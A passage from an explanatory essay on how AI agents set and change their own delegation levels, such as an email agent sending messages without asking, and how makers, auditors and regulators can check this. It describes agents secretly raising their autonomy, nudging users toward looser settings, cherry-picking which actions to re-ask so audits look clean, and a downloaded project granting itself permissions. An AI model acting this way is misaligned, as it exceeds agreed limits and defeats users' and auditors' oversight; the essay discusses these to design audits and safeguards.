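Ceilings don't adapt, so they suit narrow categories where a mistake could do a lot of harm. If Ana writes to her landlord twice a month, she loses 72 units a year by approving each message. She would lose far more under a ceiling on all her mail if the agent were good. Someone who would approve 97% of messages loses 2.1 units each time the agent asks needlessly, or 1,092 units a year.

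The last limit separates the system that predicts the level from the agent that uses it. The tests of overconfident models suggested that a second model may repeat the first one's errors, so separation is more useful for controlling who can change the setting. Claude Code's separate approving model ignores any trust settings it finds in the project folder, because a downloaded project could otherwise grant itself permissions. Its built-in rules also block attempts to bypass auto mode, unless the user has specifically asked for that. Ana's agent could similarly recommend a level while another program stored it and changed it only when she clicked. That would prevent the agent from secretly raising its level, though it could still recommend one that is too high. Separation would require extra software and, if the predictor may not read her mail, make the predictions less accurate.

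### What the companies' own documents require

The 2025 Model Spec required the assistant to stay within an agreed "scope of autonomy", which covered what it could pursue, which side effects were acceptable and when it had to pause. If a broader scope would give much better results, the assistant had to tell the user and ask for approval rather than go ahead on its own, even if going ahead seemed to be in the user's interest. The document also barred the assistant from pursuing revenue for OpenAI as a goal.

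In one of the document's examples, a user asks the assistant to plan and book a business trip to London. Before booking, the assistant lists the flights, hotel and transfers it has in mind, proposes a $4,000 budget and a 24-hour time limit, and asks whether that is right.

These rules work better for later widening of the scope than for its starting level. The document allowed a product's design to establish the scope, as with a coding assistant's option to apply changes automatically. If a predictor put Ana on "send unasked" before she had done anything, the assistant might treat that as its agreed scope and never need to widen it. The best argument against this reading is that the scope had to be "mutually understood", and Ana can hardly have understood a setting she never saw.

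OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a new version of the Model Spec on 29 October 2026. The new version organizes its guidance around five values, starting with faithfulness to human intent. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), the rule on controlling side effects is now a user-level principle, with clearer guidance on authorization. In the 2025 version, it was a root-level rule, which neither users nor developers could override.

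This may still protect people from defaults an AI sets for itself, even though it sounds like a loosening. Under the 2025 definitions, an explicit instruction could override a user-level rule, but hints from the context or the user's history could not. If those definitions still apply, Ana can tell the agent to accept a certain side effect, but the agent can't accept it based on a prediction from her past behavior.

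The new version also has a section on memory and personalization. In an example that Infobae reports, the model may use priorities someone mentioned earlier to compare job offers for her, as long as it shows these assumptions and lets her correct them. A predicted delegation level seems to call for the same treatment.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions of the spec and found them similar in philosophy and in practice. The spec describes what OpenAI is aiming for, and the company has admitted that its current models don't fully reflect it, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

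Anthropic's equivalent document is a constitution, which *Claude's new constitution* calls the final authority on how the company wants Claude to behave. But *Claude's Constitution* (2026) applies to the company's mainline, general-access models, and Anthropic says that some models built for specialized uses don't fully fit it. A separate model that predicts how much people want to delegate could be one of those. Claude Code's product rules are more specific about permissions, and some of them, such as "deny" rules, hold even if the model ignores its training. A constitution influences a model through training, which may not fully succeed.

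### Re-asking

Once an agent stops asking Ana before it sends messages, it no longer gets her refusals. To recover some of them, the agent asks her about a random sample of the messages it would now send unasked, and an auditor counts how many she refuses. The sample has to be random because an agent that chose the messages itself could ask only about those it was surest she would approve.

With Ana's weights, the agent should send a kind of message without asking only if she would refuse fewer than 10% of them. If she would refuse a share *q*, the chance that she refuses none of *n* messages is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. For *q* = 0.1, this chance drops below 5% at 29 messages, so if the agent asks her about 29 messages and she refuses none, that is good evidence that sending without asking is the right setting. If there are ten messages a week and the agent asks about one of them, this check takes about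 29 weeks and has a total burden of 87 units.

For messages where only a 1% refusal rate is acceptable, the same calculation gives 299 messages, or almost six years of re-asking for one person. A maker can reach that number much faster by pooling users. If it re-asks about 300 actions and nobody refuses any, solving (1 − *q*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05 gives *q* ≈ 0.0099, so the maker could report with 95% confidence that people would refuse fewer than 1% of the actions the agent takes unasked.

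That conclusion assumes that people refuse everything they would object to. If they notice only 13.6% of it, the share that Anthropic's paid testers stopped, the true rate could be as high as 0.0099 / 0.136, or about 7%. With Ana's weights that is still acceptable. If they notice only 5%, as testers who had already seen at least 50 prompts did, the true rate could be about 20%, twice the acceptable level. At the 13.6% rate, the maker would need about 2,200 re-asked actions without a refusal to support the 1% claim.

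The testers' rate is probably too pessimistic here, since re-asked prompts are rare and concern people's own mail. A maker can measure the real rate with planted requests, as suggested earlier for ordinary prompts, provided it never sends the messages. If a user stops 20 of 50, her rate is 40%, and the upper limit from the 300 actions becomes about 2.5%. But if the planted messages are too obviously wrong, the measured rate will be too high and the agent will look safer than it is.

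Pooling also makes it hard to tell whose setting is wrong. A refusal rate of 1% might mean that everyone would refuse one message in 100, or that one person in 100 would refuse every message. The setting is right in the first case, but in the second, that one person should go back to "ask before sending". Auditors should ask each person several times and look closely at anyone who refuses more than once.

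### Catching what prompts miss

People may notice more when they see several decisions together and aren't waiting for the agent to continue, which may partly explain why Claude Code users reject plans much more often than single prompts. In a plan-level review, Ana's agent might tell her on Monday that it intends to accept a colleague's meeting, turn down her landlord's proposed date for repairs and put off answering her sister. She would then judge the positions it takes on her behalf as well as whether each message goes out. She has to be able to strike out single items so that the audit can record which positions she objects to. A plan also covers only what the agent can foresee, so it may miss decisions about mail that arrives later in the week.

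In a delayed review, she sees a sample of the agent's messages the following evening and says whether she would have wanted to see each one before it was sent. She is under less time pressure, and she can consider what the agent did instead of a request to do it. The review can't stop a message that has already been sent, so it serves only as an audit. The outcome may also influence her, since a message that got a friendly reply will seem acceptable. Auditors should therefore show her some messages before any reply arrives.

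Two reviews of the same messages can also be used to estimate how many unwanted messages users missed both times. Suppose users answer quick prompts about 1,000 messages and refuse 10. A day later they review the same messages without seeing their first answers, and object to 30, including 6 that they had refused the first time. The prompts caught 6 of these 30, or 20%. If they caught 20% of all unwanted messages, there were about 50 in total. Users found 34 across the two reviews, so they missed about 16.

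Biologists count fish in a lake in much the same way, by marking some and checking how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. The method assumes that missing a message once doesn't make a person more likely to miss it again. But a person probably overlooks the same kinds of message both times, so the true number is likely higher than 50.

### Whether levels follow the person

A user who approves every message the AI asks about again might have been just as content at another level. A maker can test how much the starting level matters by randomly assigning users to different ones. Suppose 1,000 new users start on "ask before sending" and 1,000 on "send unasked", and after six months 45% of the first group and 75% of the second are on "send unasked". The 30-point gap, give or take about 4, means the starting level still determines the setting of roughly 30 people in 100. If the figures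 were 58% and 60%, almost everyone would have reached the same setting from either start. By comparison, the gap in insurance choices between New Jersey and Pennsylvania drivers was 55 points.

The experiment requires the maker to start some people at a level it thinks is wrong for them. The maker can reduce the harm by including only people near the threshold. If the threshold is 90%, for example, it could include people with a predicted 85% to 95% chance of wanting the AI to send without asking first. The results then apply only to people near the threshold.

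Convergence doesn't prove that the levels are right, because an agent that nudged everyone upward would also bring the groups together. The maker needs a baseline, which it can get by asking a random sample of users to choose again. These users would first see how often the agent makes mistakes, with examples, and would then choose with no default and with the options in random order. If 95% of users are on "send unasked" but only 60% of the sample choose it, something other than users' informed wishes accounts for the difference.

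Users should choose the AI's role separately for each kind of task, and expert opinion can't replace their choice. Wheeler and colleagues cite a study by Shao and others of 844 work tasks in 104 occupations. For nearly half of the tasks, workers wanted more human involvement than experts considered technically necessary.

The agent shouldn't be the one to present the choice. The analysts who worked with Claude Code mostly followed its arguments without mentioning its influence, so an agent that explained the options to Ana could influence the baseline used to test it. A fixed text written by someone else would avoid this. It wouldn't undo the effect that months with the agent had already had on her wishes, but auditors could look for that effect by comparing the fresh choices of people who started at different levels.

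### Counting proposals in both directions

Even if the agent needs Ana's consent to widen its role, it still decides what to propose. An auditor can count its proposals to loosen and to tighten, but the totals alone mean little, because a fair agent will mostly propose loosening if most users start on a cautious setting. So the auditor has to compare the proposals with the number of users whose settings are too tight or too loose, using fresh choices to identify them. The following figures for 1,000 users are invented.

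| The user's level, judged by a fresh choice | Users | Agent proposed loosening | Agent proposed tightening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too restrictive | 80 | 60 | 0 |
| About right | 800 | 72 | 16 |
| Too permissive | 120 | 12 | 18 |

This agent tried to correct 75% of the levels that were too restrictive but only 15% of those that were too permissive. Among people who already had the right level, it proposed loosening to 9% and tightening to 2%. It also proposed loosening to 12 people who already had too much delegation. More people needed tightening than loosening, so its maker couldn't justify this pattern by what people needed.

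Correcting overly permissive and overly cautious levels at equal rates would be a lenient standard. An unwanted message harms Ana ten times as much as a question, so a well-designed agent should be quicker to correct a level that is too permissive. Part of the imbalance may come from one-sided learning, because the agent gets feedback when prompts annoy users but not when its mistakes go unnoticed. The test can't distinguish this from a deliberate choice by the maker, but users would have the wrong level either way, and the maker could fix it without knowing the cause.

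Auditors should also count the changes an agent makes without proposing them first. If it tightens its defaults freely and then asks to loosen them again a week later, its totals could look balanced while it keeps asking people the same question until they agree.

### Auditors, records and what users can see

An AI's maker has the data for these audits and an interest in the results, while outsiders usually have neither. OpenAI has published tests of how well its models follow the Model Spec, but they cover only text conversations. It uses internal tests to measure behavior in agentic settings, where a model takes actions. Outside researchers can therefore check what a model writes about asking permission more easily than whether it asks before acting.

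Outside researchers can do some auditing without a company's help. *How Agents Ask for Permission* tested each commercial agent in a clean environment with a new account and a few permissions. The study gave the agent tasks that needed those permissions and repeated the tasks under each setting. It then revoked the permissions and checked whether the agent now failed and whether its menus showed the change.

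Researchers could test whether controls on an agent's self-set defaults work by creating scripted users, such as one who approves everything, one who refuses every tenth message and one who never answers, and recording which level the agent offers each. The results would show much of the rule the agent uses to set its defaults, but not what real people want.

For a full audit, the maker has to keep records of:

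- the delegation level that applied to each action, and whether the user, the agent or the product's design set it
- the predicted probability that the person wanted the action, and the threshold the agent compared it with
- whether the agent asked, what the person answered and how long she took
- every proposal to change a level, with its wording and outcome
- later complaints, corrections and returns to a stricter setting
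- the random draws that decided which actions to re-ask and where users started

The threshold is easy to overlook, but accurate predictions alone don't show how heavily the agent weighs mistakes. The 2025 Model Spec called for a partial record of this kind, with fields for the tools the assistant may use, the latest time it may work and the most it may spend. This record would show an auditor the limits of the agent's permission, but it has no separate field for who proposed those limits or why.

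Such records would be sensitive because they describe a user's mail and how attentively they read it. Auditors can run most of these tests using only counts. If they need to read messages, for instance to judge whether planted ones were realistic, they should get the user's permission first.

Users see less of an AI system's decisions than auditors would. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, most software practitioners felt they understood what an agent produced, but they doubted they could see its individual decisions and worried about its access to sensitive data. Claude Code lets users print every rule its check applies, and it lists recently blocked actions so that users can mark one for another try. In most sessions, the list gives only a fixed phrase as the reason for a block, because the checking model scores how severe an action is and doesn't write an explanation. Because the list covers only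 blocked actions, it helps people discover that the check is too strict, but someone who suspects it is too lax has to look through the record of the conversation.

OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* argues that people need to understand how an AI is treating them and why, and to be able to question it. For Ana, that could be a single page showing the current level for each kind of message, who set it and on what evidence, and how many messages the AI sent without asking last month, with a button to return to "ask before sending". The page should probably also show what other users chose when they had no default, since she otherwise has nothing to compare her own setting with.

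### Autonomy certificates

Feng and colleagues define five levels of autonomy for AI agents and propose that an outside body issue autonomy certificates. A certificate would set the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its technical specifications (such as its model, prompts and tools) and the environment it works in. The issuer could be a government agency such as the UK AI Security Institute, an AI-testing nonprofit such as METR, or a company.

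To get a certificate, the developer would hand over a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", an argument with evidence that the agent behaves at a certain level of autonomy and no higher. The issuer would run its own private tests and either grant the certificate or ask for changes. Other developers and agents could read the certificate, and the developer would have to renew it whenever the agent's specifications or environment changed.

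Feng and colleagues suggest using an "assisted evaluation" to decide an agent's level. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it falls short of a chosen success rate, a person or another AI helps, at first only by approving or rejecting actions and then by doing more in each round. The least help the agent needs to reach that rate determines its level. Starting from no help could take five rounds, so testers might begin at the level they expect and adjust from there.

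Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as separate from capability, but this evaluation largely measures capability, because it looks for the least help an agent needs to succeed. An email agent that could handle Ana's mail alone would be rated at the highest level even if its maker had designed it to ask before every message. The autonomy case is closer to what a self-set default requires, because it concerns how the agent behaves.

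A certificate could protect Ana from an agent that exceeds its ceiling, but it wouldn't show whether her level suits her. If the certificate permits "send unasked", the agent could move every user to that level without breaching it. The issuer could therefore also certify how an agent moves between levels. The developer would have to show, for example, that the agent never goes beyond "ask before sending" without a recorded choice, and the issuer could test this with the scripted users. The developer should need a new certificate after changing the rule that produces the settings, but not each time the agent learns a new setting for one person.

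### Legal rules on defaults that favor the provider

No EU or US law appears to deal specifically with the delegation level at which an AI agent starts. Several existing laws cover related cases, and they are strictest about money. Under the EU's Consumer Rights Directive of 2011, a seller needs the customer's express consent to any payment beyond the main price. A customer who had to untick a box to avoid the extra payment can claim it back. The rule covers passenger transport, so it would apply to the European railway that added seat reservations to online tickets. It wouldn't apply to an email agent that sends more messages on a flat monthly fee, because the customer pays nothing extra.

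The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, requires a clear affirmative act when a company relies on consent to use personal data. In the 2019 Planet49 case, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a pre-ticked box doesn't count. A maker that relied on consent to search Ana's mail for signs of how much she would delegate would therefore need an active choice from her. But the GDPR accepts other legal grounds, such as the need to fulfil a contract, and consenting to the use of her data doesn't mean consenting to the level of delegation the maker derives from it.

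The EU's Digital Markets Act requires the largest platforms to let people easily change default settings that steer them to the platform's own products on its operating system, browser or virtual assistant. It covers whose product people use, but contains little about how much that product may do for them. The Digital Services Act is more relevant because it forbids online platforms from using interfaces that manipulate users or seriously impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. However, it defines online platforms as services that spread their users' content to the public, which a private email agent normally doesn't do. The EU's AI Act bans manipulative techniques more broadly, but only where they cause or are likely to cause significant harm, which a slightly permissive setting rarely would.

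The US has no general federal law on defaults. The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive practices, and might do so if a maker advertised a setting as "chosen for you" after tuning it to increase usage. The Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act requires companies to disclose terms clearly and get express informed consent before charging online customers under an arrangement that treats silence as acceptance. California's privacy law goes further for personal data by not recognizing an agreement obtained through "dark patterns", interfaces that substantially undermine the user's choice.

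Personalized defaults would be hard to police under any of these laws because a regulator would need the maker's records of predictions, thresholds and proposals. For example, a maker could halve the weight its agent gives to unwanted messages without changing any of the text users see.
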